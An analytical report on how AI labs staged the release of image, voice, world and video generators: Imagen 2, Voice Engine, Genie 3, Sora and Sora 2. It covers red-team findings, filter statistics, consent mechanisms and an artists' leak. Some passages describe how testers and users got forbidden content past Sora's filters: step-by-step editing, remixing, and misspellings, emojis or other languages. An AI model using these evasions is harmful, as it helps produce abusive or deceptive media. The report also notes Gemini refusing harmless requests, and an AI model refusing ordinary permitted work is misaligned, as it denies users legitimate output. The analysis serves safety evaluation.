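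In early February 2024 Google released Imagen's successor, Imagen 2, in most countries through its chatbot Bard, which was soon renamed Gemini. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* listed the precautions: work on the safety of the training data, extensive red teaming, filters against violent and sexual output, and a block on pictures of named people. Three weeks later Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of any people.

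In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was wrong, such as those about a specific historical setting. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Google put Imagen's successor in the chatbot 21 months after announcing Imagen, and the feature failed because of an attempt to correct the kind of bias that the 2022 paper had described. Months of testing in Search did not prevent this, probably because the chatbot was a separate product with its own tuning. A red team that focuses on violence, sex and real people may also never request a historical scene.

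### Voice Engine and ElevenLabs

To generate speech, Voice Engine needs a text and a 15-second recording of a speaker. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, from which it learned to predict the sounds a speaker would make for a given text. It does not need further training for each new voice. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how the speaker would say the words, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

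OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and began private tests with partners about a year later. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, describes how five of them used it. Age of Learning made educational recordings, and HeyGen translated videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice. Dimagi gave feedback to community health workers in languages such as Swahili, while Livox provided voices for people who cannot speak. At the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in the United States, doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using sound from a video she had recorded for a school project. A fraudster could also copy someone's voice from a similar video found online.

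The partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right. They had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the system.

OpenAI also wrote that any broad release of such technology should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It "encouraged" changes that it could not make alone: an end to banks accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and faster adoption of methods for tracing where a recording came from. It did not say how far these changes had to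 go before it would release the system.

OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's most dangerous use, voice cloning, from the public. It could still sell the most ordinary use, speech in preset voices based on recordings of professional actors. The model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November.

A commentator for GZERO Media doubted that OpenAI needed a limited test of Voice Engine to understand the risks. Robocalls had already imitated President Biden, and criminals had phoned parents in imitations of their children's voices to ask for money. That is a fair objection to using the preview to discover risks, but OpenAI could still use it to test safeguards and see who benefited. OpenAI's two posts, however, gave no figures for how well the watermark or the monitoring worked.

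The start-up ElevenLabs took the opposite course and opened voice cloning to the public in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users were sharing clips in which cloned celebrity voices read out racist and violent texts. ElevenLabs said that free, anonymous accounts had made almost all the malicious clips, so it limited cloning to paying customers and released a tool for detecting its own audio. It had learned more about hostile users in a week than OpenAI could learn from months with chosen partners, but the release harmed the people whose voices those users copied. The payment rule was a weak barrier because a subscription cost only a few dollars a month. In January 2024, a phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice discouraged Democrats in New Hampshire from voting in the state's primary, and the security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs' technology.

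OpenAI now offers voice cloning to some businesses as Custom Voices, which runs on newer speech models. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" in December 2025, but still only for eligible customers who went through OpenAI's sales staff. OpenAI's developer guide listed the same restriction in late October 2026. The speaker must read a set consent statement aloud and supply a separate sample of up to 60 seconds, and OpenAI rejects the request if the voices in the two recordings do not match. Each organisation can create at most 20 custom voices.

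The consent recording is close to the speaker check that OpenAI called for in 2024, though the guide doesn't mention a no-go list. A fraudster might be able to fake the consent sentence with another company's cloning tool, which is a good reason for OpenAI to vet customers as well. OpenAI offers all its API customers a safer alternative, which lets them describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch. Copying a private individual is much harder this way because customers don't supply a recording. They also may not ask for a child's voice or an imitation of a named person.

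More than two and a half years after the preview, OpenAI still does not let the general public clone voices from recordings. Other companies already offer this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets customers in every US state except Illinois upload a voice sample and use the copied voice immediately.

### Genie 3 and Gemini Omni

Genie 3 is a world model, a system that predicts how an environment will change and how a user's actions will affect it. It turns a written prompt into a scene that the user can explore for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). The model generates 24 frames a second, taking account of each of the user's movements. Google DeepMind wanted such worlds partly for training AI agents and robots.

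Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that open-ended, real-time generation brought new safety challenges, and that a "limited research preview" would help the company understand the risks. They did not say what the challenges were, but one is probably filtering. A video service can check a finished clip before the user sees it, whereas Genie generates each frame in response to what the user does and has about 42 milliseconds to do so.

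Google opened the system to subscribers in January 2026 through an app called Project Genie, and added a new model, Genie 4, in November.

| Date | Who could use it | Some of the limits | Safety information published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | A small group of academics and creators | A few minutes in each world | Mention of new risks, no test results |
| 29 January 2026 | Adults in the US with an AI Ultra subscription | 60 seconds in each world, no changing the world by text while exploring | Three known faults, none about misuse |
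| 19 May 2026 | Adults worldwide with the $200-a-month Ultra plan | Real places available only in the US | A link to current limitations |
| 18 November 2026 | Eligible Ultra subscribers, with a waiting list for the cheaper AI Pro plan | Up to three minutes in each Genie 3 world | SynthID watermarks on all video and audio |

*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), the January announcement, had a section on building responsibly. The faults it listed were worlds that looked unrealistic or did not follow the prompt, characters that were hard to control, and the 60-second limit. Users could upload images as the starting point for a world, but the announcement did not explain how Google would check them. It said earlier testers had created a range of worlds and found new uses for the system, but mentioned no risks that they had found or Google had fixed. Google may have learned more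 about the dangers from the preview, but little of that reached the public.

The later steps added features as well as users. In May, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced that users could base a world on photographs of a real American street. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* described Genie as moving from research preview to consumer product. In November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the new model. *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that subscribers can now edit a world by typing while they explore it, and that the worlds have sound.

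Google has also kept the price high. Ultra cost $250 a month until May, when Google split it into $100 and $200 plans and reserved Project Genie for the $200 plan, according to heise's *Google's 3D world generator now creates real places from Street View*. As with Midjourney's subscriptions, the fee may discourage casual misuse, but Google more likely charges it to cover computing costs, since it has to generate a new world continuously for each person exploring.

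Google has given much wider access to Gemini Omni, a model that generates ordinary video. By September 2026 anyone with a Google account could use it for free in Google Vids, the company's video editor. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* says the company used safety evaluations and red teaming to improve the model and inform its decisions. Ordinary video is probably more useful for deepfakes than a short, explorable world, so if Google had set access by the risk of misuse alone, Omni would probably be the more restricted of the two.

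### Three meanings of "preview"

Genie 3 was a "preview" in 2025 in the sense that only invited testers could use it. Other companies use the word differently. Runway's *Research Papers* calls GWM Worlds 2, a world model that the video company presented in September 2026, "a research preview". There the term describes an early, unfinished version and doesn't indicate how many people may try it.

The Chinese company Sand.ai used "preview" for a smaller model. In August 2026 it released MAGI-2 Preview, a video generator with about 114 billion parameters. The full MAGI-2, released on 24 November, has 480 billion. According to Sand.ai's *MAGI-2* (2026), the company also trained the full model on about three times as much data. In a public contest where people compare videos from different systems, the average score rose from 998.5 for the preview to 1,150.3 for the full model. By the usual formula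 for such scores, viewers would prefer the full model's video to the preview's about 70% of the time.

This difference affects whether safety tests of a preview apply to the released model. Tests of Genie 3 during its preview could still apply, at least in part, when Google gave the same model to subscribers. Tests of MAGI-2 Preview would be a poor guide to MAGI-2, because the full model is more than four times as large and, according to Sand.ai, shows early behaviours that the company did not explicitly train for. A developer that previews a small model has to repeat its safety tests on the large one.

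### Does withholding prevent harm?

The case for withholding a system is strongest when it can do something harmful that no available system can. Imagen met that condition for only three months, until Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights and gave abusers a free alternative. Stable Diffusion was trained on data from LAION, the group whose dataset had given Google a reason to withhold Imagen.

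The case for withholding Voice Engine was weaker because ElevenLabs had already been selling voice cloning for more than a year. Even so, OpenAI's caution may have prevented some harm. ChatGPT had a far larger audience than any cloning service, and a simple voice-cloning button there could have tempted people who would never have looked for a specialist tool. OpenAI also used the preview to warn banks about voice recognition, which was useful whether or not it ever released the model.

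But restricting access kept the systems from people who could have used them well. In 2024, a hospital patient could benefit from Voice Engine if her doctors were among OpenAI's partners, but patients elsewhere had to use a rival's product or go without. Researchers could not measure Imagen's biases in 2022, when the results might have helped Google avoid its failure in 2024.

A developer can reduce this second drawback without opening a system to everyone by letting independent researchers test it and publish what they find. Google DeepMind came close when it invited academics to try Genie 3. But it said it wanted their feedback, and it did not commit in its announcement to publishing the results.

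## Sora in 2024: ten months of private testing

OpenAI announced its first video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024 and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December. In between, only red teamers and a few hundred invited artists, designers and filmmakers could use it. DALL·E 2 had gone from its first testers to open sign-up in less than six months. OpenAI published more test results for Sora than it had for DALL·E 2 and described what it had learned from each group of testers, so outsiders can judge fairly well what the private testing produced. Some of the artists came to resent their part in the testing and opened the tool to the public in protest two weeks before the launch.

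### Why OpenAI waited

Sora could turn a written prompt into a video up to a minute long. OpenAI announced it in February in *Sora*, explaining that it was showing the system early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public a sense of what AI would soon be able to do. The company planned to check every prompt and the frames of every finished video, and to build a tool that recognised Sora's output. It added that it could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology and that learning from real-world use was therefore critical, which, taken alone, is an argument for public access.

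OpenAI also had reasons to keep the public out. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports two of them from a March interview that Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the Wall Street Journal. Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL·E. Many countries also had elections that year, and Murati said OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about how it might affect their outcome. OpenAI launched Sora five weeks after the US presidential election in November.

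That timing fits Murati's concern but does not prove that OpenAI chose the date because of the election, since Sora also had technical problems. The February version took more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, and the filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get a usable one. In October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that the company still had to perfect the model, solve safety problems such as impersonation, and find enough computing power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, spoke in the same session of "hard decisions" about dividing that power among projects. Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI finally released, was much faster.

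### What the red teamers and artists changed

Outside red teamers tested Sora in two rounds. Early in 2024, they worked with a model that had none of the safeguards planned for the product. Red teamers in nine countries then tested the product itself from September into December, only about three of the ten months, while OpenAI was still building and adjusting its filters. They tested more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI thanked 20 individuals and one company, Scale AI, for this work.

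Red teamers found that Sora's safeguards were weaker against a series of steps than against a single request. A user could upload material, edit it, blend it with other clips and start again from the result. Testers sometimes reached forbidden content this way when no single prompt would have produced it, and they found that Sora's tools could turn some harmless uploads into harmful videos. Testing with typed prompts alone would have missed these problems. OpenAI responded by adjusting its prompt filters, its lists of forbidden terms and the thresholds at which its classifiers blocked content. But it did not report how many of the 15,000 generations broke the rules, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters improved between September and December.

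The artists' programme ran for about nine months. More than 300 users in over 60 countries made over 500,000 requests, an average of roughly 1,700 each. OpenAI used some of their prompts in its automated safety tests, which helped make the tests more like real use. The tests also included prompts from red teamers and prompts written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

The red teamers led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards, but the artists mostly persuaded it to loosen them. The artists explained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, and OpenAI let paying users download videos without one, while keeping C2PA metadata in the file. At launch, only ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, included this option. TechRadar complained in *Sora AI video generation is here* that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could not remove the watermark, and BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator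 Sora To The Public* also listed downloads without a watermark only under Pro.

The price limited the number of unmarked videos, but anyone willing to pay it could get a clip with no sign of AI that a viewer would notice. OpenAI had built a search tool that could recognise Sora's videos, but only its own investigators could use it. The company learned a good deal from the programme about how watermarks affected filmmakers, but very little about how unmarked clips might harm people who were deceived by them, because it had not invited those people to take part.

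The artists also led OpenAI to conclude that Sora should handle some sensitive themes more flexibly than ChatGPT did, because film-makers need them. OpenAI learned that artists valued being able to animate a picture of a real person, and it planned a small pilot rather than forbidding this or allowing it for everyone.

### The artists' protest

On 26 November 2024 a group of early testers calling themselves "Sora PR Puppets" put a page on Hugging Face where anyone could generate a video of up to ten seconds from a prompt. The page sent each prompt to OpenAI's servers using credentials the company had issued for the early-access programme. The developer Tibor Blaho examined the code and found that the page probably ran Sora Turbo, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

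The artists explained themselves in an open letter, Elwes, Akten and colleagues' *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*. OpenAI had promised to make them early testers, red teamers and creative partners, they wrote, but was using them for "art washing", meaning that their names helped persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They had three main complaints:

- Hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. A few would have their films screened after a competition, for what the letter called minimal compensation.
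- Artists needed OpenAI's approval before they could share anything they made with Sora.
- The programme seemed to be more about publicity than about creative expression and criticism.

The signatories did not object to AI art, and pointed out that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had. They urged artists to use open-source video generators instead and asked the makers of such tools to pay artists fairly. By the next day, more than 600 people had signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). Anyone could sign, so this number doesn't show how many of the roughly 300 testers agreed.

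OpenAI ended the public access after about three hours. Visitors had made 217 videos by then, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024). Most of the samples TechCrunch saw on social media carried OpenAI's visible watermark. The company confirmed that it had "temporarily paused user access", according to *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024). The protesters said the pause applied to every artist in the programme, including those who had no part in the protest.

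OpenAI could end this leak because, unlike Stable Diffusion's in 2022, it did not include the weights. But the protest showed that invite-only access depends on every tester keeping the key private. If a few out of 300 do not, the developer may have to suspend the whole test.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. It said hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to build first, and that it would keep supporting them with free access, grants and events. It said their only duties were to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. A spokesperson did not explain to TechCrunch what "responsibly" meant or which details were confidential. Artnet News asked the protesters several questions, including whether a public release would settle their complaint about gatekeeping, and they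 referred the publication back to the letter.

Another early tester defended the programme in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024). The artist considered the terms more than fair because testers got free use of a remarkable tool and a head start over other professionals, with no duty to report bugs or promote the company. The competition prizes were low, at around $1,500, but entering was optional, and OpenAI had paid for the artist to travel and exhibit. The artist also thought most artists could not follow the letter's advice, because open-source generators need expensive hardware and technical skill.

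Both sides have a point about pay. Taking part was voluntary, and at Pro prices of about 40 cents a video, the average artist's requests would have cost nearly $700. But OpenAI credited those requests with improving the model's behaviour and its compliance with safety rules, and companies normally pay for such work. The artists' argument holds even though feedback was optional, because OpenAI could learn from the prompts of people who never wrote a report.

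There is also some support for the complaint about publicity. OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a showcase from 25 March, presented films by seven early users along with their comments on the tool, which were nearly all enthusiastic. One of the seven was OpenAI's artist in residence. According to Brookings, the company also demonstrated Sora to Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery and Universal during the private testing. OpenAI may also have wanted feedback, but it was clearly preparing a market as well as testing a product.

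The complaint about approval matters most for safety, and the testers contradict each other on it. Elwes and colleagues wrote in their letter that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist shared it, while the artist in Domus remembered being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property. OpenAI's published replies did not address the point. The rule may have changed over time, or OpenAI may have approved nearly everything. If the letter is right, the public could not assume the clips it saw in 2024 were a fair sample of Sora's output, because OpenAI could hold back embarrassing or alarming ones.

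### The limits at launch

On 9 December OpenAI moved Sora "out of research preview". It said it was releasing the system now to give society time to explore video generation and develop rules and safeguards for it. Only adults with a Plus or Pro subscription could use Sora. OpenAI left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, citing rules on online safety and content moderation (Hersey, *OpenAI video generator Sora not rolling out in UK, EU*, 2024). It opened Sora there on 28 February 2025 (AFP, *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain*, 2025).

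Only a small group of testers could upload pictures or videos of people, and even they could not upload any showing minors. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) described this as a bar on making any videos of humans. OpenAI's documents describe a narrower limit, since other users could still create invented people from text descriptions. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with DALL·E 2 in July 2022, when it blocked uploads containing realistic faces.

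Davies (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases AI video creator Sora* that Altman said moderation would start out "a little conservative" and asked users to complain if OpenAI got it wrong. So many people tried to join that OpenAI stopped creating new accounts on the first day. Sign-ups were open again by 16 December, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (Crouse, 2024).

Later that month, OpenAI let Plus subscribers generate unlimited videos over the holidays, at slower speeds, because its graphics chips were less busy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus users unlimited access to Sora* noted that subscribers still could not animate images of people. The quota of 50 videos a month was thus mainly a way to ration computing power, while the limit on uploads was a safety measure kept even when OpenAI had spare capacity.

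### How much the test figures prove

OpenAI published test results for three of Sora's safeguards: those against nudity, deceptive election content and pictures of children.

OpenAI tested Sora's safeguards against nudity and suggestive content on about 200 samples that should have been blocked. The checks on prompts and uploads caught 97.25% of them, and the whole system, including the check on finished videos, caught 97.59%, missing roughly five. With so few samples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, based on a standard confidence interval. OpenAI tightened its thresholds after seeing the results, so the system it launched may have done better.

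The gap between the two percentages is about one sample, so the output check stopped only about one of the five or six items that the earlier checks had missed. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that the output check was good at catching nudity the earlier checks missed. OpenAI also did not report how many harmless requests its nudity filters blocked, although the otherwise favorable tester in Domus complained that some filters rejected innocent prompts and images.

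OpenAI reported that the election filter had a recall of 98.23% on about 500 artificial prompts. Its precision, the share of blocked items that broke the rules, was 88.80%. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, so the published figure is a poor guide to how often the filter would frustrate honest users. If half of the 500 prompts were deceptive, the filter would have wrongly blocked about 31 of the 250 harmless ones, or 12%. If it made mistakes at that rate on real requests about elections, and only one in a hundred of those was deceptive, more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes.

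OpenAI tested its classifier for detecting real children on almost 5,000 images and published the counts. The percentages printed for the two groups of adults do not match those counts and appear to be swapped.

| Images | Number tested | Flagged as a real child | Correct, by the counts | Correct, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% | 99.28% |
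| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% | 69.24% |

The slip is small, but it understates how often the classifier mistook photographs of adults for children, which was 2.6% of the time, not 0.7%. More seriously, the classifier missed 34 real children. This sample was much larger than the one for nudity, so the true miss rate can be estimated more precisely, at about 1.5% to 3% for images like these. Other classifiers looked for sexual content involving minors, so a miss did not mean that Sora would produce abusive material. Most of the classifier's mistakes, though, involved pictures of fictitious children, so they mainly affected animators and illustrators.

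OpenAI acknowledged that age-estimation software may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it did not break down its results by race. It also recognised that Sora's videos might be biased and asked red teamers for their impressions, but it published no measurement. Three months after the launch, WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reported on a review of hundreds of Sora videos. The review needed no secret access or adversarial skill, so OpenAI could have done and published a similar one during private testing.

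Other gaps are harder to excuse. OpenAI had built tests for violence and self-harm but gave no results for them. It also gave none for the filter against misuse of a person's likeness, although Weil had cited impersonation as one reason for the delay. OpenAI had disclosed in May 2022 what share of DALL·E 2's images its systems flagged, but it published no such rate for the 500,000 requests to Sora.

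### What the long wait added

A shorter private test could have produced most of this evidence. The red teaming of the actual product took about three months. OpenAI could have run 200 nudity samples in a day, and artists could have explained their dislike of watermarks within weeks. The 500,000 requests did not need nine months either, because 2,700 users working at the same rate would have made as many in one month. A larger group would probably also have been more varied. OpenAI may not have had the computing power for that many users at once while the model was slow.

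The extra months mattered more for the product and its timing. They let OpenAI make Sora fast enough to sell, build a child-safety classifier specifically for it, and withhold a realistic video generator from most people until after the US election. Waiting out the election is the strongest safety argument for a delay this long, because faster testing could not have replaced it. But its value is uncertain, because competing tools such as Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had reached users while Sora was still private, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of 'art washing'* observed. Anyone determined to make a fake campaign video therefore had alternatives. Nana Nwachukwu, an AI governance consultant, told Crouse that the delay was "certainly commendable" but that it was too early to say how well OpenAI's safeguards would work.

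Ten months of testing also did not settle whether the public could safely upload pictures of real people. Artists had shown that the feature was useful, and red teamers had shown that its filters needed strengthening, but neither group could show how often ordinary subscribers would try to animate an ex-partner or a classmate. OpenAI limited the feature to pilot users, watched closely what they did with it, and released the rest. This was a more useful form of staged release than the long private test, because OpenAI could gather evidence about the riskiest feature without keeping everyone else waiting.

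## Sora 2: the evidence and limits at launch

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, less than ten months after the first Sora went on sale. The new model generated speech and sound effects to match its pictures. OpenAI also launched a social app, called Sora, built around videos of real people, the feature it had handled most cautiously in 2024. Users made ten-second clips, posted them to a feed and "remixed" one another's work by changing the prompt. They could also record a "cameo", a likeness of their own face and voice, and allow other people to put it into videos.

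OpenAI published a system card on the same day. It shows roughly how often the filters caught six kinds of forbidden video in a set of deliberately difficult cases. But many of the app's dangers depended on who appeared in a video, what that person had agreed to and how many people saw it, and the card has no figures on those.

### From a staff test to invited users

Bill Peebles, the head of Sora at OpenAI, compared the first version to a "slot machine" and considered Sora 2 far more dependable. At a press briefing, Field watched a clip of Sam Altman with an enormous juice box and could not tell whether it was real (*OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes*, 2025).

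The Sora team had tested cameos among themselves for several months, but the rest of the company received the app only in the week before launch, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The announcement mentions enthusiastic "testers" but describes no outside programme like the artists' programme for the first Sora. Employees can find bugs and say whether an app is fun, but they are unlikely to bully one another with fake videos in front of their employer.

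The first outsiders came from the United States and Canada. OpenAI gave priority to heavy users of the first Sora and to Pro subscribers, then to customers on cheaper plans and finally to free ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*. Each new user could invite four more people. If OpenAI had admitted 10,000 people and everyone had used all four invitations, the app would have had 850,000 users after three rounds, and OpenAI would have picked about 1% of them. OpenAI could slow this growth by holding back codes, but it had little control over who joined through them.

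In the system card, OpenAI presented the invitations as part of its gradual approach to safety, and in the announcement it said it wanted people to "come in with your friends". Both motives are plausible, the second because a social app is less useful to people who don't know anyone on it.

### Risks from the feed and the cameos

To test a video generator, a developer gives it a prompt and checks whether the video breaks a rule. Each violation counts the same, but in an app with a feed, the recommendation software may show one harmful clip to a dozen people and another to a million. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, called the Sora app "an amplification of something that has been scary for a while" in NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025).

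In *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that such a service could become addictive, that people might use it for bullying, and that AI video could degenerate into a "slop feed". OpenAI therefore favoured posts from people a user followed and videos likely to inspire new ones, and said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. But OpenAI's later *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) says the ranking could also take account of likes, comments and remixes, all of which a cruel or shocking clip can attract.

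Remixing made it harder to judge each video separately. Red teamers had evaded the first Sora's filters by editing a video in steps. In the app, a different person could make each edit, so OpenAI might see no pattern of misuse in any one account.

*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos and found users recommending misspellings, emojis and other languages to get forbidden prompts past the filters. Other users discouraged the misuse of real people's images. Some commenters had briefly forgotten that they were watching AI, even on a platform devoted to it. The sample is small and comes only from videos with at least ten comments, so it cannot show how common any of this was.

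Cameos added the risk that an innocent-looking video could harm the person in it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo and found that a stranger had made a video of her pregnant. The stranger's profile was full of similar videos of women, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, found it hard to imagine a classifier that could protect people from this, because there are so many fetishes. Software that grades one video at a time would allow a clip of a pregnant woman, which is usually the right decision.

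*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises three layers of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues proposed for generative AI in 2023: what a system can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, including effects that appear only at scale. All the figures in the Sora 2 card belong to the first layer. This was common practice. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) reports that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interacted with a system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

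### Consent for cameos

To make a cameo, a user recorded a short video in the app, turning their head as instructed and reading out a series of numbers. The video gave OpenAI the face and voice to copy. According to TIME (2025), it also recorded the person's consent and served as a liveness check, which is evidence that a living person was in front of the camera. An impostor who played an old celebrity interview should fail, because the celebrity would not be reading the right numbers. Within three weeks, the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender disputed the strength of the check.

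The user then chose who could use the cameo: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. OpenAI treated the person shown as a "co-owner" of each video, who could see other people's drafts, withdraw permission and delete finished videos. Co-owners could also stop others from remixing a video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite*. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" and edited its launch posts to match, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Officially Launches Video Generator Sora 2, Now With Social Feed* quotes the original promise: "Only you decide who can use your cameo".

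Axios reported that the person shown could approve each use. Field reported more exactly that OpenAI's staff said they might require approval before posting in the future but did not yet. People therefore had to notice a draft and act on it themselves. Someone who slept for eight hours could wake up to a video that thousands had watched and some had downloaded.

Users could also choose who used their likeness but had little say over what those people made with it. A user who gave a friend access agreed in advance to whatever the friend typed, within OpenAI's general rules. At launch, users had almost no way to set narrower limits, according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*. Scientific American reported that the boxer Jake Paul let others use his cameo, and viral clips soon showed him shoplifting.

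### The limits at launch

Besides requiring consent for cameos, OpenAI set six other limits. Each addressed a particular danger and left a gap.

| Limit | Main danger it addressed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations, in two countries | Misuse growing faster than OpenAI could respond | Users chose most of the later arrivals |
| No video uploads | Altering real footage | Making false footage from text |
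| No uploaded photos of realistic people | Deepfakes of private individuals | Misuse of a cameo by someone with permission |
| No public figures from text prompts | Political deception and defamation | Videos of dead public figures |
| Recorded consent for cameos | Use of a likeness without permission | Videos the person would not have approved |
| Stricter thresholds for minors | Harmful videos of minors, or shown to them | Teenagers whom OpenAI took for adults |
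| Watermarks and C2PA metadata | Viewers mistaking a clip for real footage | Removing the marks |

As with DALL·E 2, OpenAI refused requests for public figures and photographs from which the model could copy a private person. Together, these limits were meant to ensure that a living person appeared only through a cameo. By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed this rule, and users could upload photos of family and friends after declaring that they had consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

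The first Sora was for adults only, but OpenAI lowered the minimum age to 13 for Sora 2. It applied stricter filters to users it believed to be under 18 and to uploads that seemed to show a minor. It also limited how many videos teenagers saw in the feed each day and prevented adults from starting conversations with them. These protections depended on recognising teenagers, and the system card listed age prediction among the features OpenAI was still investing in.

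OpenAI described its watermark in three different ways. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) makes the broadest promise, that at launch "all outputs carry a visible watermark". In the system card, OpenAI promised one on downloaded videos. Field quotes a third statement, that OpenAI might omit it for some Pro subscribers on the website unless the video showed real people. The third is probably the most accurate, because OpenAI had already let paying users of the first Sora skip the watermark. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* disputes the claim that every video carried C2PA metadata, based on one user's tests.

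### How OpenAI tested the filters

OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts through red teaming and sorted them by type of use and by policy. It ran each one through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which does not refuse requests, to produce rule-breaking videos for testing the filters. OpenAI graded the videos and turned them into an automated test. It then ran the product's safety stack, which scanned the frames, captions and audio transcripts, and measured what the filters blocked.

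The first two columns of figures are the results that OpenAI published, and the last two restate them as errors.

| Category | Violations caught (recall) | Harmless videos allowed | Missed per 1,000 violations | Blocked per 1,000 harmless videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 | 38 |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 | 24 |
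| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 | 30 |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 | 9 |

The self-harm filters missed the fewest violations but blocked the most harmless videos, so OpenAI apparently set them to block borderline videos. That is reasonable because a missed violation could contribute to a death, though it may frustrate someone making a film about recovery.

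In the sexual content results, the filters caught more violations and blocked fewer harmless videos when a video used a real person's likeness. Stricter filtering alone cannot explain both differences. OpenAI's extra checks for real people may have been better at distinguishing violations from harmless videos, or the prompts in that category may have been easier. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

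The figures may understate how well the product protected users. OpenAI says the test scanned the video and its sound but doesn't mention scanning the typed prompt. If the test left out the prompt filter, that filter might have blocked some of the requests that led to videos the scans missed. The ordinary model may also have refused requests that the helpful-only version accepted.

Suppose users request one million videos a day, and one request in every 1,000 is for violence that breaks the rules. At the rates for violence, the filters would catch 951 of those 1,000 requests and let 49 through. If they also blocked 3% of the other 999,000 requests, they would stop about 30,000 harmless videos, more than 30 for every violation they caught.

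The figure of 30,000 is almost certainly too high, because the test prompts came from red teaming and many of the harmless ones were probably close to breaking the rules, such as a boxing match or a battle scene. A filter is much less likely to block an ordinary request, such as a cat on a skateboard. The figure of 49 depends on the invented rate of one violation per 1,000 requests, and OpenAI did not publish the true rate.

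People who want a forbidden video can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but a trick that works once may keep working until OpenAI discovers it.

### A comparison with the 2024 card

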